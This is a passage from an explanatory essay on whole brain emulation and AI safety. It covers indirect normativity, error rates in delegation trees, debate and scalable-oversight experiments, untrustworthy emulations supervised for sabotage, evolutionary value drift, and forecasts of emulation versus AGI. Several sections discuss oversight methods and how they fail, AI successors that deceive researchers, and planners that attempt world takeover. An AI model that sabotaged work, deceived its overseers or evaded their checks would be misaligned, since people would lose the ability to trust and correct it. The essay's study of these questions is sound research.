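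*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already given an emulated person the different task of setting an AI's goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano's proposal is a precise procedure of this kind. It starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The emulated person uses the computer to think for as long as necessary, then decides how to score outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize that score. Nobody has to run the procedure, because the AI only needs to reason about what the person would decide.

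Christiano's proposal would obtain the description of the brain by searching for a model that explains scans of it, so the person at the centre of the proposal is a neural sideload. Christiano thought the proposal was the first exact statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

Readers of Christiano's summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, doubted that one person could create and organise a community of other emulated people and keep everyone's values from drifting over what might be centuries of thought. Christiano agreed that values might change. For instance, someone who worked out that they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people.

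Another reader questioned whether the AI could work out what the person would decide. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the scans. People could still guess that the person would object to torture, but the AI could not infer this from the definition alone. Someone replied that the AI could study living people or ask them. That may work, but it makes the AI depend on evidence outside the definition.

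The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the proposal hides ethical choices in technical ones. For example, designers might leave hunger out of the model because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who suffer. The designers would also have to choose whose brain to use, at what age, and how long to run it, and each choice could change the result. The forum post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* complains that the plan hands the whole problem to uploads when living people could work on it directly.

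### How mistakes add up

Suppose a copy divides a question into three subquestions, other copies divide each of those into three more, and this continues for four levels. Counting the original question, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers. If each is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹²¹ ≈ 30%

If three copies answer every question and their majority answer is used, the error rate per answer falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance that the whole tree is right rises to about 96%.

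However, copies of one person share an education, habits and blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The table assumes that all three copies get some of the same questions wrong and that their other mistakes are independent.

| Share of each copy's mistakes that all three make together | Chance that all 121 answers are right |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| A tenth | 86% |
| Half | 54% |
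| All | 30% |

Three identical emulations could easily belong in the last row. If developers start them from the same saved state, give them the same input and add no randomness, they will all give the same answer, and voting will not help. To get different answers, the developers would have to vary the wording, the starting state or the person. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, though, because a copy that combines three replies may notice that one of them makes no sense.

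Delegation also uses a lot of labour. If each of the 121 answers took 15 minutes, the tree would need about 30 person-hours, which would cost roughly $240,000 at the $8,000 an hour calculated earlier for an uncompressed emulation. Voting would triple that. Developers would therefore probably need distillation before they could delegate on a large scale.

### Experiments on dividing problems

Copies of a language model, like copies of one person, all have the same knowledge and weaknesses. Several groups have trained models to delegate to copies of themselves. In a recursive language model, software keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The model writes short programs that send pieces of the document to fresh copies of itself and combine the replies.

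Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained such systems on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In one experiment, they trained the system to find information in texts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested it on texts of two to four million tokens. The delegating system's scores on long tasks rose along with its scores on short ones. The same model without delegation often did better during training, but much of the improvement disappeared when the texts got longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that each copy in the delegating system receives a short, familiar piece, however long the whole task is.

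They then trained a newer model of similar size on artificial exercises in delegation. On difficult tasks with long inputs, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the same model using the same software but without this training, and it produced about half as many tokens. An earlier paper, *Recursive Language Models* (2025), reports a median gain of 28.3% for a small model after training on only 1,000 examples. In both cases, the tasks were difficult mostly because there was so much material, and a single copy could already handle each piece. The case for amplifying emulations, however, depends on problems that nobody yet knows how to divide.

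A mathematical result suggests that suitable divisions always exist. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively into subtasks that each need exponentially less working context than a single chain of reasoning would. Finding the right division is a separate problem. When they trained a small model on the board game Go, they used examples generated by an exact search program.

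Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far voting can go once somebody has found the division. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh copy of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move, and copies kept voting until one move was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of completing s moves without a mistake is

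(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

When one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. For the tree of 121 answers at 99% reliability, a lead of two would raise the chance of success to about 99% and take only slightly more than two votes per answer.

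The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but here they were not fully so. With independent mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when they accepted rambling or badly formatted replies, and discarding those replies removed much of the problem. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. Every copy also had the correct strategy in its prompt, so the experiment tested careful execution, not the harder work of deciding what to do.

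### Experiments on judging the answers

Somebody also has to decide which answers to believe. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments.

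| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate and take a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate results are real improvements, but guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Among people who read a debate, scores on a related question also rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, though chance could easily explain that difference. Debate was less reliable for AI judges. GPT-5.2's score rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%.

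Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss their answers in groups. When the judges were alike, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while in diverse groups the pattern reversed. The result for similar judges is a bad sign for plans to have copies of one person check each other's work by discussion.

Debaters can also cooperate to find the exact point on which their disagreement depends, so the judge has to check only that point. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% under some conditions.

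*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that dividing a vague question may produce vague subquestions. For example, researchers might ask how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether its successor is deceiving them. Experts would disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine every conclusion that relied on it. Division is still worthwhile if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

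Oversight also depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison across four games, in which every oversight method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate worked best for a given gap. Iterated amplification tries to keep the gap small at each step, but the person at the top is no more capable at the end than at the beginning.

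### Superorganisms and untrustworthy emulations

Human teams often fail because their members want different things. Copies of one emulation would begin with the same aims and memories, and some might be willing to let a manager delete them if another copy carried on the work. In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. He argued that competition would favour such groups because they would coordinate well. They might help solve global problems that need cooperation, but they would also be better able to override everyone else's values.

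The first useful emulations might not be faithful enough to trust. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered until they could do productive work. A company or government that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that did not. Shulman therefore proposes using the untrustworthy emulations, under human supervision, to develop better ones quickly.

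Supervision would limit the speedup. Suppose emulations could do 90% of a project a hundred times as fast, while human checks took up the other 10% of the original time. By Amdahl's law, the project would finish about nine times as fast. If checks took up only 1%, it would finish about fifty times as fast. If emulations ran at a more realistic five times human speed, spending 10% on checks would matter less, reducing the speedup from five times to about 3.6. Shulman concludes that supervised emulations could still speed up research greatly. But supervisors would need to spot sabotage in work they might not fully understand, and a copy of the same emulation would make a poor inspector because it would share the saboteur's motive.

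### Raising intelligence by evolutionary search

Developers could try to make uploads more intelligent without understanding how brains work. They would make many copies of an upload, change each one slightly at random, test them all, keep the best and repeat the process. A LessWrong contributor who proposed this thought it could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of improved minds designs a better one. The contributor also expected that a careless project would change the upload's values badly.

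A simple model shows why. Suppose each generation contains 1,000 altered copies, and measure changes in units of the spread that the alterations produce in one generation. The best of 1,000 copies will typically score about 3.2 units above the average on the test. Let r be the correlation between test scores and some other trait, such as concern for other people. After g generations,

expected change in the trait = 3.2 × r × g

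random drift in the trait ≈ √g

If r is −0.1, ten generations would lower the person's concern for others by about 3.2 units, and random drift would typically shift it by a similar amount in either direction. After 100 generations, the expected loss would be 32 units and the typical drift about 10. Even a trait unrelated to the test would drift, and a person's values probably depend on very many traits.

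The contributor suggested waiting a long time between generations so the improved uploads could study the process and learn how to protect their values. Developers could also stop after a modest improvement and have the smarter uploads work on safe AI instead. Both would require everyone with the technology to cooperate, so the contributor favoured strict regulation or a monopoly. Most random changes to a brain would be harmful, so the search would create many psychologically broken copies of the volunteer. People who would agree to that, and to a risky early scan, might be less cautious than most, which could also cause trouble.

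Hardware would slow the search. A thousand emulations at 20,000 chips each would need 20 million H100-equivalents, half of the projected world total. At five times real time, giving each copy a subjective month to attempt difficult problems would take six days and cost nearly $6 billion in total. A search on this scale would be hard to keep secret.

### Imitating people to keep AI safe

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*, by the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, proposes copying people without modifying them. Researchers would put a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and videos, and record what they typed. They would then train a model to predict the typing. This model would in effect be a text sideload of the household, and the researchers would freeze it and run many fast copies. Cohen asks whether enough copies could prevent anyone from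 building a dangerous AGI. He prefers a flexible organisation to HCH's fixed tree, with some copies acting as managers who move workers between tasks.

One critic feared that training might produce a planner far more capable than the people recorded, because planning without human limits may be simpler to describe than planning with them. Cohen replied that such a planner would predict extreme behaviour, such as attempts to take over the world, and that training would rule it out because the recordings would contain no such behaviour. The critic answered that neural networks seem to learn general ideas suddenly and correct the details later, so a network might learn powerful planning before it learned how limited human planning is. Cohen's argument is strongest for an ideal learner that weighs every explanation against the evidence, which no existing network does.

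Another objection was that dangerous AI might arrive first because imitating people is harder than pursuing a goal. An imitator has to reproduce even irrelevant quirks, since nobody knows which details are safe to leave out, while an AI that pursues a goal has to model people only as closely as the goal requires. Cohen accepted this for narrow tasks such as chess, but thought that any AI capable of taking over the world would also need a good model of how people reason strategically. He also argued that an imitator would only have to imitate people accurately in the situations it would actually face.

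Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning agents, goes further and treats AI alignment as a gradual form of uploading. He notes that a faster copy of a person would probably care about that person at least a little, and might share nearly all of their aims. He suspects that any AI that reliably serves someone's wishes will have to contain something close to an emulation of them. If so, an AI that is learning about its user is a partial upload of that user, and its designers must keep it safe until the upload is complete.

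Wyeth's method resembles brain imitation learning, with a task that gradually gets harder. The network begins with up-to-date recordings of the person's brain and body, from which it can almost read off the next action. The trainers then supply older and older recordings, so that the network has to reproduce more of the person's thinking. He wants them to start with an untrained network, because a large language model might already be more capable than the person and only be role-playing them.

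Wyeth takes seriously the argument that predicting a person is harder than being one. A simulation only has to do one of the things the person might do, whereas a predictor has to work out how likely each of them is. The recordings are meant to make prediction easier. If they leave only one likely action, predicting it takes no more ability than simulating the person. He later added that the main obstacle is the outside world, because the network will have to learn to predict any influences on the person that it doesn't receive as input.

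His readers raised objections about what would happen after the upload was finished:

- A fast copy would soon have very different experiences from the original, and its values might change. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their own values have changed. The reader called this close to a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they ended up with.
- Some people would be dangerous even if the copy were perfect. Wyeth would upload at least ten people, who could restrain one another.
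- A rival could abandon human limits and build minds that hold a million items in working memory at once. Wyeth hoped that regulation would prevent this or that early emulations would find an answer.

Wyeth concedes that emulations would probably be less efficient than ordinary AI, perhaps by a growing margin. His plan therefore works best if governments pause more dangerous research while emulations catch up. Without a pause, emulations would have to learn to improve themselves safely, which he considers very hard.

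### When the starting copy is flawed

An ordinary organisation has some protection against its members' faults because different people have different ones. An organisation of copies loses most of it. Suppose n copies estimate a quantity and a manager averages their answers. If one copy's typical error is σ and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

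σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If their errors were independent, averaging the answers of 121 copies of an emulation would reduce the error to one-eleventh that of a single copy. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only 29%, and adding a million more copies would hardly help.

Delegation can make a shared bias worse. A person might habitually understate risks by 10%. If an estimate passes through five copies of that person on its way up the delegation tree, and each lowers it by 10%, the final figure is 41% too low. Distillation would then build the bias into the next model, so its estimates would already be too low when they reached the person.

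Game-playing systems can correct such errors because they eventually win or lose, but iterated amplification has no outside score. As Christiano and colleagues explain, a good answer is defined only by how the person combines the replies, so the training can't reveal flaws in the person's judgement.

Emulations would be easier to test than employees. Before making more copies of an emulation, developers could return it to the same saved state thousands of times and see how it behaved when tired, flattered or threatened. They would probably still miss a flaw that appears only after a year of unusual work.

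Using several different people would do more to reduce shared mistakes. This would be easy with text sideloads, since each new person adds only another set of files, but the sideloads would still share the errors of the language model behind them. Uploading each additional person would require another complete brain scan, so the first organisation of uploads might consist entirely of copies of one person.

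## Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

Copies of good researchers could speed up AI research only if they existed before AI systems were doing the same work. Most people who have compared the two routes expect AGI to come first. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known exception.

### Copying without understanding

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview, Hanson compares the brain to an old computer program and describes two ways to move such a program to a new machine. A programmer can watch it, guess how it works and write a replacement, or write an emulator that makes the new machine act like the old one and run the original program unchanged. The second way works even if nobody understands the program. Emulating a brain this way, he says, would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and a signal-processing model of every kind of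 brain cell. He expected all three within roughly a century.

To write an emulator, a programmer still has to know exactly what each instruction did on the old machine. For a brain, that means knowing how each kind of cell responds to its inputs and how experience changes its synapses. Hanson's comparison therefore works well for wiring, which a scan can capture without anyone knowing what a circuit is for, but less well for plasticity rules, which a scan does not show.

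Hanson's forecast also rests on his view that AI is progressing slowly. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He had left graduate school in 1983 because AI demonstrations impressed him, but over nine years in the field he learned that such demonstrations are a poor guide to how far there is to go. He preferred to track how much the economy spends on AI compared with human workers, a share that had long been tiny and was rising very slowly.

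Hanson wrote this when GPT-3 and DALL-E were news, and AI revenue has since grown quickly. He had also bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in a single quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, though that is still a very small share of the world economy. In 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*.

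Emulation might also arrive suddenly. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that emulating a brain is more like stealing a technology than designing one. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could spend years getting better at picking locks without obtaining any of it, then acquire it all at once. But brain research produces partial results all the time, and AI developers can use them.

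### The spillover argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on risks from advanced AI, debated Hanson on a blog in 2008 and expected programmers to write a self-improving AI before anyone emulated a brain. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulation could not come soon because it needed several technologies that did not yet exist, while AI might in principle come from one unexpected insight. He thought these technologies might be ready by very roughly the middle of the century.

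Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who doubted that brain recordings could produce a faithful copy, said in a forum discussion that emulation might be 100 years away. He stressed that nobody really knows, and he would not rule out brain-like AGI within 20 or 30 years. In his view, emulation could arrive first only if researchers copied the brain without learning how its algorithms work, which he considered very unlikely even with dedicated funding.

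Byrnes's view relies on what people often call the spillover argument:

1. A faithful copy of a person needs almost everything: the wiring, the behaviour of each cell type, the plasticity rules, the slow chemistry and the drives.
2. Researchers will work these out gradually, and some will take much longer than others.
3. A capable AI needs only some of them, because developers can train a network to supply the rest.
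4. Developers will therefore probably be able to build brain-like AGI before anyone can finish an emulation.

AISafety.info compares predicting whether emulation could arrive before AGI to predicting in 1900 whether the first flying machine would flap its wings. Studying birds could teach engineers enough aerodynamics to build a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is much simpler than a mechanical bird. Anyone with an almost working mechanical bird could probably have turned it into an aeroplane.

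The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a wiring diagram can be useful without explaining anything. The fruit fly model described earlier predicted feeding behaviour from the connectome without its makers having to discover a general principle of intelligence. The forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful accepts that connectomics might be safe, or even helpful, as long as nobody uses it to reverse-engineer how brains learn. But a team that used only the connectome would have an emulation whose synapses could not change. The essay estimates that a copy that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, and language models already exist. To make something more valuable, the team would need the plasticity rules, which AI developers would also most like to have.

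The essay argues that it would be impractical for one well-funded project to do all the work in secret and publish nothing until it had a complete emulation, because staff change jobs and even the news that a method works would help rivals. The project would also be tempted to train a network to fill any gaps in its knowledge of the brain. That could make the emulation more capable without making it more like a person, and it would show AI developers how to do the same.

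Some developers are already looking for ideas in the brain. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, which is far more than anyone spends on emulation in a year. One neuroscientist there described the aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

### How much AI has taken from neuroscience

If spillover were strong, neuroscience should already have contributed a lot to AI. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, its influence rose and then faded. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system replayed past experience somewhat as the hippocampus does, and it learned from errors in predicted reward, which resemble the signals of some dopamine neurons. By about 2020, many researchers had concluded that simple methods with more data and computing power beat hand-crafted ones, including those inspired by the brain. The transformer, the network design behind language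 models, draws little from neuroscience.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts 20 major ideas in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network used for images, both of which date from before 1990. It finds a weak connection for five others and none for the remaining 13, which include backpropagation, transformers and diffusion models.

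The memo then estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI:

years saved = F × I / S

F is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I is the investment, and S is yearly spending on the kinds of neuroscience most relevant to AI. With F at 3%, I at $100 million and S at about $1.4 billion, the result is 0.002 years, or a little under a day. The memo gives a range of a few hours to four days. The formula doesn't include the time until AGI because its two effects cancel. A longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to speed up, but it also makes the investment a smaller share of neuroscience spending over that period.

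The estimate is rough, and its author made it with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. It also averages over very different outcomes. The memo includes a separate scenario with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces an insight that brings AGI forward by five years. That would save an average of one year per decade, so F would be 10% instead of 3%, and nearly all of the effect would come from one unlikely event.

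The net-harm essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood so far, so the history does not refute it. Its warning is about a project getting close to a working emulation, while the memo's figure is for a modest investment in a field still far from one. A day may therefore be a fair estimate for the next $100 million but far too low for a project about to succeed.

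Byrnes expects neuroscience's influence on AI to grow again. According to Asterisk's account of his theory, most of the brain learns from experience, while a smaller part, fixed by evolution, determines what is rewarded. He doubts that language models will become general and expects AI developers to end up with a design similar to the brain's. If he is right, neuroscience might help them choose the rewards. If language models are enough, AGI will arrive without help from brain research and still come before emulation.

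### What counts as arriving first

AI in late 2026 already meets some tests that people once proposed for AGI. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Paid work is harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

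Whether this is nearly AGI depends on the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a harder standard, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

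An economic test is stricter in another way, because companies need time to put AI to use. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager between the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it should expect to profit only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

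The answer also depends on what counts as emulation. The first human emulation might be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, or a copy that cannot form memories. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* excludes such weak cases by requiring an emulated human who is functioning, lasting and sane. Emulation will almost certainly not arrive before Legg's minimal AGI, because nobody will emulate a human by 2028 when even a mouse connectome does not exist. It has a realistic chance of arriving first only under more demanding definitions of AGI, and only if AI progress slows before meeting them.

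### Forecasts of emulation

The most explicit model of when emulation might arrive is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He ran 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once the slowest of three requirements is ready:

arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

The hardware part of each scenario combines a level of biological detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices. In the scenarios, serious scanning research begins within the following 30 years and succeeds about ten years later. The time needed to turn scans into a working model varies much more widely, because Sandberg found no good way to estimate it.

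In the model's scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg's dates exclude the 20% of all runs in which computers never became good enough.

He acknowledges that most of the inputs are his own guesses. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model makes computer prices approach a permanent minimum by about 2040. With an older price dataset, the median moved only to 2059, but the share before 2040 rose to 10% and computers never became good enough in 51% of runs.

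Hardware now looks like less of an obstacle than Sandberg assumed. If an emulation filled 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $600 million, which is within his budget range. If that level of detail is enough, the date depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg warned that emulation would then arrive with less notice, because computers could already be powerful enough to run many copies when the last scientific problem was solved.

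Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, has a somewhat earlier central estimate. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and that either could cost ten times as much. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories.

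In an October 2025 archive of Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019), the combined estimate of 173 forecasters was November 2073. On another question at that time, 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. That question will have no result if neither emulation nor human-level AI exists by 2060, so the forecast doesn't cover cases where the first of them arrives later. In an earlier Metaculus forecast, 71 participants gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning a bet that emulations will come before other forms of AGI.

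Smaller, play-money markets give higher odds for emulation, but their conditions are easier to meet. *Human whole brain emulation before 2100* stood at 80%. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* stood at 38%, with only seven traders. One commenter on that market, who has published papers on emulation, had become much more pessimistic about its chances of arriving before AGI.

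AI experts have long disagreed about whether emulation matters. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking which research approaches might contribute most to AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. At an AGI conference, 46% of respondents chose whole brain emulation, but no respondent from the 100 most-cited AI researchers did.

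Only 29 of those 100 replied, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each had been as likely to choose emulation as respondents overall (29%), the probability that none of them would choose it would have been about one in 20,000. The question was about contributions, though, so it does not measure how many people expected emulation to come first. Overall, 42% of respondents chose algorithms from computational neuroscience, far more than chose emulation, which fits the spillover argument.

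Predictions about AI also have a poor record. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll at a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary. Asked when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

| Event | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064 | Sandberg, 2014 |
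| Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later | Schons, 2026 |
| Full emulation of a human brain | November 2073 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| AI that can do most professions | Median 2040 | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 |
| AI that beats top professionals in all desk work | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
| Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Legg, November 2026 |

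### A simple race

The probability that emulation arrives before AGI depends on more than their median arrival dates, because either could arrive much earlier or later than its median. The simplest assumption is that each technology's chance of arriving in a given year stays constant until it arrives. If the median is 10 years for AGI and 40 years for emulation, AGI is four times as likely to arrive in any short period, so emulation has a 20% chance of arriving first.

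That is too generous, since emulation has almost no chance of arriving in the next few years. Suppose it is impossible for the first d years and then has a constant yearly chance, set so that its median stays the same. The probability that it comes first is

P = 2^(−d/A) × A / (A + E − d)

where A is the median number of years to AGI and E the median number of years to emulation. The first part is the chance that AGI has still not arrived after d years. The second is the chance that emulation wins from there. With A = 10, E = 40 and d = 20, these are 25% and 33%, and emulation's overall chance falls to about 8%.

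| Scenario | Median for AGI | Median for emulation | Emulation impossible for | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chances | 10 years | 40 years | 0 years | 20% |
| Delayed start | 10 years | 40 years | 20 years | 8% |
| AGI very soon | 3 years | 40 years | 20 years | 0.1% |
| AGI around 2050 | 24 years | 40 years | 20 years | 31% |
| Huge emulation budget | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years | 25% |
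| Huge budget, AGI very soon | 3 years | 20 years | 10 years | 2% |

Whether emulation could come first depends most on when AGI arrives. With a median of five years to AGI and 48 years to emulation, the formula gives about the same probability as Metaculus, 1%.

The shape of the AGI forecast can matter as much as its median. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thinks AGI will either come this decade or may take much longer, because companies cannot keep increasing their AI spending at the current rate and progress should slow if the current effort falls short. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and a median wait of 40 more years if it doesn't, the chance that emulation comes first is 26%, even with the delayed start for emulation. The chance is only 1% if AGI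 has the same five-year median but a constant yearly chance of arriving. Someone who expects AGI very soon can therefore have a reason to take emulation seriously, as insurance against being wrong.

All these figures treat the two dates as independent, which probably overstates the chance that emulation comes first. Better AI speeds up neuron tracing and brain modelling, so emulation is most likely to arrive early if AI progress is fast, and in that case AGI will probably arrive early too. A stall in AI would delay AGI, but it would also deprive emulation researchers of some of their best tools.

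### Money and pauses

Emulation research is so small that a large budget could change its prospects. The memo estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it, with funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies, by comparison, spend hundreds of billions. Schons thinks a serious attempt to emulate a small animal would cost about $100 million. He puts the cost of the first human emulation at tens of billions, which the largest AI investors could also afford.

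Money would help most with microscopes, staff and data storage. It would help less with discovering plasticity rules, since nobody knows which experiments would be enough, and each stage of the work depends on the one before. Investors also have little reason to fund emulation, because an early emulation would cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, while money put into AI brings in revenue now. Partly for this reason, the memo's author thinks AI-scale spending on emulation is unlikely before AGI.

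A halt to AI development would more reliably improve emulation's chance of arriving before AGI. In the delayed-start scenario, a 20-year halt followed by the same ten-year median for AGI would raise that chance from 8% to 33%. A 30-year halt would raise it to 53%, because emulation would be possible for ten years before AGI was. Governments would have to enforce the halt for decades while still letting researchers use AI to trace neurons.

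Governments might instead call a halt when AGI is very close or has just arrived, and use the existing AI to build emulations in much less time. If a halt is equally likely to collapse each month and lasts a year on average, it has a 37% chance of lasting the 12 months the memo allows for building an emulation. The memo estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would shorten those 12 months by only about nine days. Even under the most favourable assumptions about the halt, this would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point.

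### If AGI comes first

AGI would remove much of the work that now makes emulation slow. It could proofread a connectome without human help, choose the most informative experiments and write better simulation software. But people or robots would still have to grow neurons, slice brains and wait for chemical reactions.

The plasticity rules, which describe how synapses change, would probably come first. To learn them, experimenters could grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and neither a cleverer experimenter nor better algorithms would speed that up. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. AI could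 also simulate the molecules in a synapse. One such simulation would currently cost between $20,000 and $2 million, but better algorithms could make it far cheaper.

Next, researchers would test the method on at least one mouse, since they could not repeat a human scan that had missed something important.

The memo's plan for a human scan divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block takes four to five days to process, mostly because gels need time to set and labels need time to soak in. Finishing the scan in a year would require 16,000 fast microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Finishing in three months would require four times as many microscopes and workers.

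The memo's stages add up to about six months if everything works the first time and companies spend around $10 billion on equipment. Its author thinks more than a year is realistic. Schons doubts, for similar reasons, that AI will shorten his timeline dramatically. He thinks fast progress on some steps will not produce a similar speedup in the whole process, which has dozens of stages that can each fail.

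Testing could take longer than scanning. Researchers would have to watch a living mouse for a year to find out whether an emulated mouse ages, learns and forgets as a living one does over that time. If they skipped this test, they would know little about how an emulated person would change over a year.

In December 2024, 49 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* gave it a 1.5% chance, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. This is much more pessimistic than the memo. The two views can be reconciled because the memo is about how fast a superintelligent AI could achieve uploading if people gave it money, factories and a volunteer, while the first AGI may be no better than a good human scientist, and its owners may have more profitable uses for it.

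### Uploads and sideloads

For uploads, the delayed-start figure of 8% looks like a reasonable upper estimate unless AI progress slows sharply or governments stop it. The figure is based on a median of ten years to AGI, which is later than some leading developers expect, but it leaves out the help emulation researchers would get from AI. It also includes any working human emulation. An upload of a chosen person would probably come later, since Schons expects a generic brain first. A generic brain that worked as well as a person would be a form of human-level AI.

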